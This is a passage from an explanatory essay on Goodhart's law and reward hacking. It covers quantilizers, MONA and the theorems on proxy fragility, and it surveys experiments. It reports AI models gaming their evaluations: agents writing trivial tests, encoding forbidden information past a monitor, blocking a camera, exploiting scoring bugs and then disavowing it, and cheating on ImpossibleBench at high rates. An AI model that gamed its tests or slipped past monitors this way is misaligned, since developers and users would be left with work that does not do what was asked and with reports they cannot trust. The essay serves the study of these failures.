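When scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average score while incurring almost no penalty. It behaves as before nearly all the time, and with probability *c*/*t* it produces an output that scores above *t*. This adds at least roughly *c* to the average score, however large *t* is, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as *t* grows. Suppose the original policy scores above *x* with probability 1/*x*<sup>3</sup>, and *c* is 10. The trained policy could score above 1,000 in one output out of a hundred, with a divergence of about 0.15. It could also score above a million in one output out of 100,000, with a divergence of about 0.0003. In both cases its average score rises by at least 10 and the penalty hardly increases. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) offers a partial fix, a penalty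 based on Rényi divergence instead. For any fixed limit on that divergence, it keeps the reward from growing without bound for a class of tails that includes some heavy ones but not power laws like 1/*x*<sup>3</sup>.

Real reward models seem less prone to this problem. Kwa and colleagues measured the scores that two open reward models gave to 30,000 random sequences of text, and the scores that one of them gave to 16,000 outputs from a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked approximately normal, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences that the reward model would score too highly. A policy that used the best one they found 1 percent of the time would have gained less than 0.03 points of reward, at a divergence of about 13. However, they searched only part of a space of more than 10<sup>2000</sup> sequences, and both reward models were small by current standards.

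Light tails are not enough for safety, because the reassuring theorems also assume that the error is independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues give a simple case in which it isn't. True values follow a normal distribution, and the proxy makes normally distributed errors on options of middling value and none on the others. Its errors average zero at every level of value. Under strong optimisation the expected true value still falls back to zero, since only middling options can have huge scores. They suspect that this kind of dependence explains earlier experiments in which optimising a reward model for long enough made the outputs worse.

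So the case for premise 2 depends on the errors being larger, or more biased upward, for worse options. Heavy tails make it much easier for a long list of options to wipe out the benefit of choosing, but they don't make the agent do worse than the average option unless error and value are linked in this way. How often they are linked depends partly on what the proxy leaves out, which a separate group of theorems on reward hacking covers.

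### Limiting the search

If searching too hard for a high score causes trouble, one response is to search less hard. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) has a related theorem about limiting an agent's capabilities. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises an imperfect proxy does worse than an uninformed agent unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information. A proxy with modest information becomes useful again if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

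The best-understood way to limit the search is the *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor devised at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment non-profit. A quantilizer needs a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a careful person would take each one. It ranks the actions by the proxy and picks at random, according to the base distribution, from the top fraction *q*. With *q* = 1 it imitates the person. As *q* approaches zero it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions the person might take.

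*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses a three-output example of Goodhart's law to show why this might help. Two common outputs, each with a probability of 49 percent, have true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. A third has a probability of 2 percent and a true quality of 0.4. The proxy scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so it orders the common outputs correctly but ranks the rare, worst one first. Sampling from the base distribution gives an average quality of 0.743, while maximising the proxy gives 0.4.

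A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 draws from the top tenth of the distribution. The bad output fills 2 of those 10 percentage points and the best output fills the other 8, so the average quality is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.80. With *q* = 0.5, the average is 0.88. With *q* = 0.02, the quantilizer can draw only the bad output.

Taylor proved a bound on how much harm a quantilizer can do. Let γ(*a*) be the base probability of action *a*, and let *c*(*a*) be a cost that the proxy misses, which is never negative. The quantilizer drops all actions outside the top fraction *q* and scales up the rest to fill the gap, so it can't multiply the probability of any action by more than 1/*q*. Adding up over all the actions gives

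E[cost of quantilizer] ≤ Σ (γ(*a*)/*q*) *c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) × E[cost of base distribution]

According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that from the base distribution, and from a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same guarantee gets a higher proxy score.

The bound does not depend on the number of options. Suppose a careful clerk in the office assistant's job would use the password reset improperly in one decision out of 100,000. A 0.01-quantilizer based on that clerk would do so at most once in 1,000 decisions, whether it had four tools or four hundred. Adding a million disastrous plans to the list would not change this limit if the clerk would never choose them. A new tool raises the bound if the clerk would sometimes misuse it, because that misuse raises the base distribution's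 expected cost.

This is the clearest theoretical answer to the claim that risk must grow with the action space, but an agent that uses it gives up much of its ability to find better plans. If the proxy scores in the base distribution are normal, the trade-off looks like this:

| *q* | Average proxy score, in standard deviations above the base average | Limit on expected cost, as a multiple of the base |
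|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1,000 |

Each further gain in the score is smaller than the last, but the guarantee weakens tenfold each time. Quantilizing also takes a lot of computation. The natural way to build a quantilizer is to sample many actions from a model of human behaviour and keep one of the best, so *q* = 0.001 takes about a thousand samples per decision. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post that works through this construction, concludes that a quantilizer has little advantage over the underlying model, because whatever makes it more powerful also makes it more dangerous.

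The guarantee can also be worthless, because it only limits expected harm to a multiple of the base distribution's. It therefore depends on a base distribution that people can trust, and a model trained on human behaviour will sometimes imitate a malicious or reckless human. If the base distribution has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, the limit for a 0.001-quantilizer is one in a thousand. *When to use quantilization* shows that the guarantee also depends on what kind of value the proxy misses. Only pure imitation has a guarantee if the effects the proxy misses can be good or bad without limit. If the missed losses are bounded but the missed gains are not, the agent may do better to maximise the proxy.

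Long plans cause a further difficulty. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. This can happen when an agent quantilizes separately at each of *k* steps, which can multiply the probability of a particular sequence by as much as (1/*q*)<sup>*k*</sup>, or 10 billion for ten steps and *q* = 0.1. The exponential growth that the bound seemed to have removed therefore returns as plans get longer. An agent can avoid this by quantilizing over whole plans, but it then has to sample whole plans and know how likely a careful person would be to carry out each one.

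### Training agents to be short-sighted

Another approach limits the search over long plans during training. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, addresses *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a step for everything that follows from it, so the agent can learn a series of steps that earns a reward only at the end. MONA bases the reward for each step only on its immediate result and an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. The agent can still learn to follow long plans, but only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

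They tested the new method in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and its reward depended on whether the program passed those tests. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. Under the new method, it earned less reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided on the loan from the summary. The data were artificial, and nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. The ordinary agent learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary, and a monitor failed to notice. The short-sighted agent did not learn to do this. In the third setting, a simple grid world, agents trained to look further ahead learned to block a camera to collect a reward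 twice.

The method doesn't require anyone to foresee or detect the bad plan, which is valuable if the number of possible plans is growing too fast for people to check. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it does nothing about hacks that take a single step, such as writing a program that looks up the expected answers. When they based the overseer's approval on simulated outcomes instead of judgement, the hacking returned. The agent also won't learn excellent plans that the overseer fails to appreciate, such as the move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of the time. The language-model experiments had only two steps each, so they are weak evidence about agents that take hundreds of steps.

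### A cap on optimisation

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues for a limit on how strongly developers optimise general-purpose AI. Its argument rests on theorems that compare the tail of the proxy's error with the tail of the true goal. If the goal has the heavier tail, more optimisation keeps helping. As the error's tail becomes relatively heavier, optimisation first stops helping and then does harm. Developers can't write down the true goal, so they can't measure the error's tail or tell in advance where the harm begins. The paper concludes that they should leave a safety margin, either by ending training early or by restricting the model's capacity.

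The uncertainty they describe is real, but it also makes their proposal hard to apply. If the breaking point is unknown, nobody can tell whether a given cap is below it, or so far below it that most of the benefit is lost unnecessarily. The theorems hold for particular families of distributions, so calling harm the "plausible default" for general-purpose AI also depends on a judgement about how people's goals and proxies differ. A cap on training also doesn't limit the search an agent does afterwards, so a model whose training stopped early can still compare a million plans if it has the tools and time.

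## How exact a goal must be as the options multiply

Premise 3 is that a specification must become more exact as an agent's options multiply. Exactness can be measured by the share of outcomes that a proxy scores correctly, by whether it ranks policies in the right order, or by how many things it includes that people care about. Theorists have studied all three measures, and how fast the requirement grows depends on which one is used.

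### A railway with ten switches

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) asked how accurate a proxy must be before an agent of unlimited power can safely maximise it. In their simplest model, the world has finitely many states, each of which people value from 0 (the worst imaginable) to 1 (the best). Training gives the agent its own scores, the proxy, and the developers deploy it if these differ from people's values in at most a fraction β of the states. A proxy is *catastrophic* if maximising it ever harder drives the expected value for people down to that of the worst state, whatever the starting point and method of optimisation.

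In their example, two trains are approaching a railway junction where an agent controls two switches. People want both trains to go straight. An unnecessary turn causes a delay, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| Train 1 | Train 2 | Value to people | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Straight | Turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Turns | Straight | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Turns | Turns (crash) | 0.0 | 1.0 |

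The agent's scores are right in three states out of four, so they pass any test that allows 25 percent disagreement, yet the agent crashes the trains. Cross and colleagues proved more generally that if some states are better than others but none is perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass whenever the allowed disagreement β is at least 1 divided by the number of states. One such proxy copies people's values but changes the score of the worst state to 1. If β is any smaller, a single wrong score fails the test, so only people's exact values pass.

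Each extra switch doubles the number of settings. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, so a proxy with one fatal mistake would still pass a test that requires 99.9 percent agreement. With twenty switches and over a million settings, such a proxy would pass even if the test required 99.9999 percent.

This strongly supports premise 3 if exactness means accuracy, but an accurate specification need not be long. A designer who writes down a value for every combination of switch positions has 256 times as much to write for ten switches as for two, but the instruction "avoid collisions, then minimise delays" may be enough in both cases.

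### Worlds with many perfect outcomes

The requirement is looser if people consider some states perfect. When people's values take at least three different levels, a catastrophic proxy can pass only if

β ≥ (number of perfect states + 1) / (number of states)

The proxy has to score the worst state too high and every perfect state too low, because any perfect state it scored correctly would tie for first place. If 100 of the 1,024 railway settings are perfect, it must score 101 of them incorrectly, so a test that allows 9 percent disagreement would reject it. The same test would work for a million settings if a tenth of them were perfect. The required accuracy therefore doesn't have to rise with the number of options, as long as the number of perfect options grows at the same rate.

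However, the test only rules out proxies that lead to the worst outcome under every method of optimisation. A proxy could score all 100 perfect settings correctly and also give the crash a 1. An agent that chose at random, with equal probability, among the top-scoring settings would then crash the trains about once in 101 attempts. The perfect settings also have to be at the top of the scale. If the best 100 settings were worth only 0.9, a proxy that gave the crash a 1 would rank it above them all.

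Cross and colleagues also studied worlds that vary continuously, such as a fixed number of atoms moving in a box. There, the test requires the agent's scores to rarely differ from people's values by more than some tolerance. They proved that a catastrophic proxy can pass however strict the test is. To build one, they lower people's highest values slightly, within the tolerance, and add a thin spike that gives the worst state a score of 1. A second, downward spike keeps the scores covering the full range. In a one-dimensional world tested evenly, a test that allows larger errors in one case per million would pass this proxy if each spike were narrower than half a millionth of the world.

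They describe this proxy as not particularly natural, and expect that among proxies that pass a strict test, the most natural ones would be well aligned. A score that can't change steeply could not contain such a spike, but it could contain a broad bump, and bumps are harder to find in worlds with more dimensions. A bump that spans a tenth of the world in every dimension fills a tenth of a one-dimensional world but only one ten-billionth of a ten-dimensional one.

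### Hackable rewards

An agent chooses among policies, so it may be enough for a proxy to rank policies correctly even if its scores are wrong. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and the true reward *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

J<sub>true</sub>(π) < J<sub>true</sub>(π′) and J<sub>proxy</sub>(π) > J<sub>proxy</sub>(π′)

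Here J is the total reward that a policy earns on average, usually with later rewards counting for less.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen, the proxy and the true reward form an unhackable pair, because the one omitted room cannot outweigh a room that the proxy counts. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable. Cleaning the attic then scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although those two rooms are worth 2.

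The same reasoning works for a house of any size. If all the rooms are worth the same, a designer can leave one room out of the proxy but not two. One room is a third of a three-room house but only a twentieth of a twenty-room house, so the proxy has to become more complete as the options multiply. But a hackable proxy can still be useful, since a robot rewarded only for the attic will at least clean the attic.

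### Why small adjustments cause trouble

The proxy that omits the kitchen is safe only if the robot can do no more than clean each room or leave it uncleaned. If it can also clean each room with some probability, the proxy and true rewards become a hackable pair. For example, if the robot becomes one percentage point more likely to clean the attic and two points less likely to clean the kitchen, its proxy reward rises by 0.01 while its true reward falls by 0.01.

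Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens on every set of policies that contains an *open set*. Roughly, this means that the set includes a policy whose probabilities can all change slightly, in any combination, without leaving the set. The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ R(*s*, *a*) F<sub>π</sub>(*s*, *a*)

R(*s*, *a*) is the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*. The visit count F<sub>π</sub>(*s*, *a*) is how often the policy π does so, with later occasions discounted. A policy's total reward is the sum of each reward multiplied by its visit count. Because this sum is linear in the visit counts, each reward function has one direction in which the total rises fastest. If the proxy's direction differs from the true reward's, some small change in the visit counts raises the proxy total and lowers the true one. The only safe proxies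 are therefore those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does and useless ones that give every policy the same score.

Considering only policies that score well on the proxy does not help, because that set still contains an open set. Considering only nearly deterministic policies does not help either, because a policy that takes its most likely action 99 percent of the time can still vary in what it does the other 1 percent.

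The theorem gives less support to premise 3 than it may seem to. It applies equally to an agent with two actions and one with two million, so it doesn't show that the problem grows. It also sets no minimum size for the reversal, which could be too small to matter.

### Finite sets of policies

Skalse and colleagues proved that a safe and useful imperfect proxy exists on a finite set of policies. Their proof gradually changes the true reward into its opposite. Just before two policies first swap places in the ranking, they tie. The reward function at that point can serve as the proxy because it treats the two policies as equal when the true reward doesn't, but puts no pair in the wrong order.

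A safe proxy may not be much simpler than the true reward. Skalse and colleagues analyzed an environment with two situations and two actions, which has four deterministic policies. Reward functions can produce 12 of the 24 possible strict rankings of these policies. For each of those 12, a simplified proxy could safely treat the two policies as equal in only one of the six pairs.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected the theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one straight line. For example, a robot with a single room might have three policies, which are to clean it never, half the time or always. Any reward function favours cleaning, opposes it or is indifferent, so a proxy must rank the three policies perfectly, exactly backwards or not at all, which leaves no room for a harmless mistake. The paper describes its correction as minor, since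 most sets of policies are more varied than this.

Developers may not need a proxy that ranks every policy correctly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition of hackability "particularly strict" and proves its repaired proxy unhackable on a set of just two policies, the one that maximises the proxy and a reference policy. This guarantee is much smaller, but it covers whether optimising the proxy has made the agent worse than the reference, which matters to developers.

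### Mistaken predictions

Even a perfectly stated goal is not enough if the agent mispredicts what its actions will do. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theory to *world models*, which predict how the environment will respond to an action. A world model is *exploitable* if it ranks two policies in the reverse of their true order. On any set of policies that contains an open set, every world model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies correctly or rates them all the same.

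For finite sets of policies, conditions like those that guarantee a safe imperfect proxy do not guarantee a safe imperfect world model. In the paper's counterexample, one policy earns a reward at every step, one never does, and a third earns it in only one of two situations. Every possible world model ranks these three correctly, so no safe model can rank them imperfectly. The missing guarantee does no harm in this case, and whether simple conditions would supply one is an open question.

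The paper also calculates how large a reversal can be, which is more useful for judging premise 3. Suppose that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and that the model's probability for any result of a single action is off by at most δ. If the agent plans over an effective horizon of *h* steps, the model and reality can't disagree about two policies by more than B in both directions, where

B = *h* − *h* / (1 + (*h* − 1)δ)

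With an error of one percentage point and a horizon of 10 steps, B is 0.83, or about 8 percent of the largest possible total reward. With a horizon of 100 steps, B is 49.7, or about 50 percent. Some environments reach this bound, so no tighter general bound is possible.

To keep the limit at 8 percent over 100 steps, the error would have to fall to about 0.09 percentage points, roughly an eleventh of what it was. The required accuracy therefore grows roughly in proportion to the length of the plans, much more slowly than the number of possible plans.

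### What the proxy leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) modelled a world in which people value several features, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. The agent maximises a proxy that includes only some of these features. They proved that if the agent settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the agent could reduce it and use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy includes.

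One example is a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, and the squares of these four quantities can't add up to more than 100. The highest possible total is 20, with 5 of each. If the system pursues only revenue and engagement as a proxy for all four, it raises each to about 7.1. If the other two can't fall below zero, the total is 14.1, or 71 percent of the best. With 100 features instead of four, the best possible total is 100, but the same proxy still achieves only 14.1. A proxy of fixed size therefore captures a smaller share of what people want as the agent can trade off more features.

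Driving a valued feature to its minimum can still leave the world better off overall. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example in which people value happiness *x* and beauty *y* equally, so the true value is *x* + *y*. Neither can be negative, and resources limit them to 2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> ≤ 20. The best state has 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An agent that maximises only happiness ends up with happiness at 4.25 and no beauty. If the world started with 3 of each, the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, the total rises from 4 to 4.25.

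Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved a stronger theorem, which gives conditions under which the true value falls below any given level. It assumes *compactness*, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Neth objects that even under this assumption, the loss depends on how far an omitted feature can fall. In the happiness example, beauty cannot fall below zero. If it could fall to −10, the agent would push it there to gain another 0.07 units of happiness, and the total would be −5.7.

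Neth's other objection is that compactness excludes any measure of value with a limit on how bad things can get. Proxies can fail under such measures too. If we rescaled happiness plus beauty to lie between 0 and 1, the agent would still choose the state with no beauty.

Neth proposes two conditions instead. Under *Minimal Balance*, every best state has at least one omitted feature above its minimum, so maximising the proxy misses the best state. Under *Actual Balance*, some omitted feature starts above its minimum, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state, so maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they were. Both conditions hold when the world starts with 3 units of each feature, but only Minimal Balance holds when it starts with 2.

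These long-run results don't show when the loss begins. Starting from 2 units of each feature, an agent could use spare resources to raise happiness to 4 without reducing beauty, lifting the total from 4 to 6. It would then lose most of this gain if it gave up all the beauty for the last quarter-unit of happiness. Neth suggests stopping when things get worse, but acknowledges that people may not notice in time or know what caused the decline.

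The theorems also help explain how new tools make a specification inadequate. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that if the agent leaves the omitted features unchanged, and the proxy values the others correctly, every gain in the proxy is a real gain. An assistant that can only file messages can't insult a client, so its goal need not mention courtesy. Once it can send mail, the same omission matters because the assistant could be rude to a client. New tools can thus make a harmless omission harmful, which is the most convincing reason to accept this half of premise 3.

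### Getting the weights wrong

A proxy can include every feature and still weight them wrongly. Cross and colleagues proved that such a proxy can lead to an outcome worth η or less to people if and only if some efficient state is worth η or less to them. A state is efficient if no feature can increase without another decreasing. In their restaurant example, an agent whose proxy includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might still sacrifice satisfaction entirely to serve as many meals as possible.

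How wrong the weights must be is a separate matter. In the happiness example, suppose that the agent maximises happiness plus some fraction of beauty:

| Weight on beauty | Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 0.5 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 0.1 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Halving the weight loses less than 3 percent of the achievable value. The agent reaches the worst efficient state only if it undervalues beauty by a factor of at least 19. A designer who remembers to include a feature can be fairly careless about its weight here, although errors would matter more under other resource limits.

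### Counting tools and messages

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, link specification directly to the number of tools. They treat the quality of an agent's work as having many dimensions, at least one for each tool and one for each pair of tools that interact. With *T* tools, if a fraction α of the pairs interact, there are at least

*T* + α*T*(*T* − 1)/2

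dimensions. If a fifth of the pairs interact, this comes to 19 dimensions for 10 tools and 1,090 for 100 tools. Developers who evaluate one dimension per tool would cover 53 percent of the dimensions in the first case and 9 percent in the second. Unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools, the share covered falls towards zero.

The quadratic growth is an assumption, however. Wang and Huang justify it by analogy with software projects, where the number of connections between modules grows in the same way. They also assume that evaluating each dimension takes at least some fixed amount of effort, which excludes the possibility of a general rule that covers thousands of interactions with little effort.

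They also conclude that reward hacking becomes more severe without limit, but this doesn't follow from their model, in which an agent divides its effort according to a mixture of what the evaluation rewards and what people want. Suppose the two count equally, all dimensions matter equally, and quality rises with the square root of effort. If developers evaluate one of two dimensions, the other gets 40 percent of the effort it should. If developers evaluate one of 1,000, each of the others gets 99.7 percent. The share of dimensions evaluated has fallen from a half to a thousandth, but the distortion has almost disappeared because there is so little evaluation left to distort the agent's choices. Neglect of the unevaluated dimensions would remain severe if the agent cared about almost nothing except its evaluation.

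Another way to measure the work of specification is to count the messages that a person and an AI must exchange before they agree. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, considers two perfectly rational parties who want their estimates of how good an outcome is to differ by at most ε, except with probability δ. For one task with D possible states, the number of messages they need is at most of the order of

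D + 1/(ε<sup>2</sup>δ<sup>2</sup>)

D can double with every switch or other yes-or-no detail, so this quickly becomes impractical. Nayebi also proves that no method can avoid the work of agreeing on exponentially many separate tasks, and finds that the limits are much worse for parties with bounded computing power.

The dependence on D comes from assuming that the two parties start with different beliefs. Nayebi cites an earlier result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showing that parties with the same prior beliefs need only about 1/(δε<sup>2</sup>) messages, however many states there are. A person and an AI never share all their beliefs, but a model that has learned a lot about what people ordinarily expect may need much less explanation than one that starts from nothing. Whether this saves enough work is an empirical question.

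### How likely are the bad proxies?

A proof that a bad proxy exists doesn't show that training will produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that estimating the danger would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce. Machine-learning models tend to learn simple functions. A rule that scores every railway setting sensibly except one that causes a crash seems more complicated than a rule without the exception, so training may be less likely to produce it. But what counts as simple depends on the language used to describe the rule, and nobody knows which language best represents a real training process.

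When the mistakes in a goal are random, the goal must also be more accurate as the options multiply. Suppose the best railway setting is worth 0.9, and each setting has a 0.1 percent chance of getting a random score between 0 and 1 instead of its true value. With ten switches, there is about a 10 percent chance that some wrong score exceeds 0.9 and determines what the agent does. With twenty switches, this is almost certain. To keep the chance at 10 percent, the error rate must fall by the same factor as the number of settings grows.

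Random mistakes usually do less harm than a catastrophic proxy would, because they lead the agent to a random setting rather than the worst one. On a busy railway, though, a random setting could easily cause a crash. Mistakes in training are unlikely to be random, and their results could be better or worse than this.

Skalse and colleagues similarly write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts a policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward as evidence against the proxy, even if the agent would never find that policy. A robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward function would undervalue doing so. Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting the set of policies or the strength of optimisation, and Cross and colleagues likewise suggest designs such as quantilizers.

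A less strict approach assumes that the proxy is imperfect but still correlated with the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains an agent to do well under the worst reward function consistent with a given level of correlation. This protects against a range of mistakes without anyone having to list them, but only if the assumed correlation is right. Neth warns that correlations can disappear under optimisation. Features that used to rise and fall together may stop doing so once an agent starts sacrificing one to increase the other.

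## Experiments on capability and failure rates

The theorems about proxies show that an agent with more options can do more harm, but only experiments can show how often trained agents do. Premise 2 is that harm becomes more likely or more severe as the effective action space grows. Early experiments on small agents support the claim about likelihood in some settings. Recent tests of language-model agents support it much less, because several of the most capable models now cheat least often. The premise therefore now depends more on the claim about severity.

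### Nine faulty rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on deliberately faulty rewards, then scored the agents by the true reward. They wanted to know what happens as an agent's "optimization power" (the range of policies it can effectively search) grows. Greater optimization power is close to what premise 2 calls a larger effective action space.

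The experiments used four simulated environments. In the first, an agent controlled some of the cars in highway traffic. In the second, it set the level of social distancing during a COVID-19 epidemic in a city modelled on Austin, Texas. In the third, it chose a dose of insulin every five minutes for a patient with type 1 diabetes. In the fourth, it played the Atari game *Riverraid*, in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies.

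Some of the nine proxies weighted the right considerations incorrectly. Others measured the wrong quantity, or measured the right one in only part of the environment. For each proxy, Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of many sizes, the largest 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest.

| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? | Suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|
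| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards high average speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Gives health too little weight | No | |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Diabetes | Counts health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |
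| *Riverraid* | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | |
| *Riverraid* | Rewards survival without shooting instead of points | No | |

The true reward fell in five of nine cases. Pan and colleagues chose the faults, and three of the five cases come from one traffic simulator, so this fraction is not an estimate of how often faulty rewards cause harm.

In the other two cases, the larger networks did better at part of what people wanted. In the epidemic, they tightened restrictions earlier, which kept intensive-care use and average restrictions low. The true reward fell because it also counted the political damage from restricting people before they could see an outbreak. In the diabetes case, the larger networks made dangerously low blood sugar less likely but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one avoided visit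 would pay for about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks used enough extra insulin that treatment still cost more overall, though a patient who could afford it might prefer it.

### The car that never merged

The clearest case of harm comes from a task where cars join a highway from a ramp. The designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge their car into traffic, which slowed the cars behind it a little. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp and leave it there.

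A calculation with made-up numbers shows why this scores well. Suppose ten cars each have 10 kilometres to travel. If the car on the ramp merges, all ten drive at 50 km/h and arrive in 12 minutes. If it stays on the ramp, the other nine drive at 60 km/h, and the average speed of all ten, including the stationary car, rises to 54 km/h. Those nine arrive in 10 minutes, but if the tenth takes an hour, the average commute rises to 15 minutes.

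The behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size, where the proxy reward jumped and the true reward dropped. The same thing happened in three other cases. A developer who tested only smaller networks and extrapolated from them would have expected the car to merge.

The proxies were not obviously bad either. In most cases the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, even in fully trained agents, although the correlation was weaker than early in training. This is a mild version of what Neth warned about.

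Pan and colleagues also tried to catch the bad policies automatically by measuring how much each one's actions differed from those of a trusted policy. They tested three simple detectors on five of the faulty rewards. Each detector did well on some but scored below 60 percent on at least one, on a scale where guessing scores 50 percent.

### Finer actions and longer training

Network size is only an indirect measure of an agent's options, but Pan and colleagues also ran a test that varied the options themselves. They rounded the traffic agent's chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, so a smaller step gave the agent more and finer actions to choose from. As the step shrank, the proxy reward stayed roughly level and the true reward fell.

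This result is direct evidence for the first half of premise 2, since the network's size did not change. It is also a little puzzling, because the agent wasn't trading true reward for a higher proxy reward. One possible explanation is that finer control adds policies that score equally well on the proxy but differ in other ways, and training does not favour the ones people would prefer. But the test covered only one environment.

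Better information had a similar but weaker effect. When the simulated city tested more people at random for infection, the agent earned about the same proxy reward and slightly less true reward. In *Riverraid*, under the proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight, longer training at first raised both the proxy and true rewards, but the true reward then declined. Larger networks had not caused this decline under the same proxy, so a proxy's flaw can appear when one kind of capability increases but not when another does.

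The other *Riverraid* proxy shows that a faulty reward can be harmless. It rewarded the plane for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, which raised the proxy reward and happened to raise the score too, because the plane earned points by passing checkpoints. Some agents instead earned a high proxy reward through a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulator kept running.

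### Tests that no honest program can pass

Pan's agents learned only from their reward, but language models are also trained on a great deal of text about what people want, so their failures need a different explanation. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code during METR's evaluations. When METR questioned them, the models disavowed cheating and showed an understanding that users would not want it. Stating the goal more exactly may therefore not help much with such agents.

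Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured such cheating without judging each case. They took programming tasks from two existing test sets and had a language model alter the tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while one test requires it to return false for 7. They told the agents to follow the instructions, and to stop and report any test that conflicted with them. An agent could pass only by breaking the instructions, so its pass rate showed how often it cheated.

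ImpossibleBench measures how often models cheat on coding tasks whose tests can't be passed without violating the instructions. It uses 349 tasks from real software projects and 103 shorter algorithm problems. Each task has two versions, one that changes a single expected answer in the tests and one that adds a test contradicting an existing one. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, cheated on 76 percent of the software tasks with a changed answer and 54 percent of those with contradictory tests. It cheated on 2.9 percent of the algorithm problems with a changed answer.

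Zhong and colleagues concluded that stronger models generally cheat more, but Anthropic's newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. The experiment's design accounts for some of the general pattern, because an agent that tries to cheat and fails counts as honest. A weak model can therefore get a low cheating rate just because its attempts fail.

Small changes to the set-up affected cheating rates more than most changes of model did. GPT-5 cheated on 92 percent of the algorithm problems with contradictory tests when given loose instructions, but on only 1 percent when given the strictest ones. Strict wording helped less on the software tasks, but letting agents flag a task for a human and stop cut GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 percent and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49 to 12 percent. This option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

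Zhong and colleagues also tested the same models with different sets of tools. On the software tasks, agents with a fuller set solved more of the original problems and cheated more on the impossible ones. On the algorithm problems, most models cheated more with tools, even when they solved fewer of the original problems. These results support premise 2 more directly than a comparison between models does. But the effect may not come simply from having more options. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the models are more inclined to cheat when they have tools because developers mostly train them with tools.

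### Similar rates from different failures

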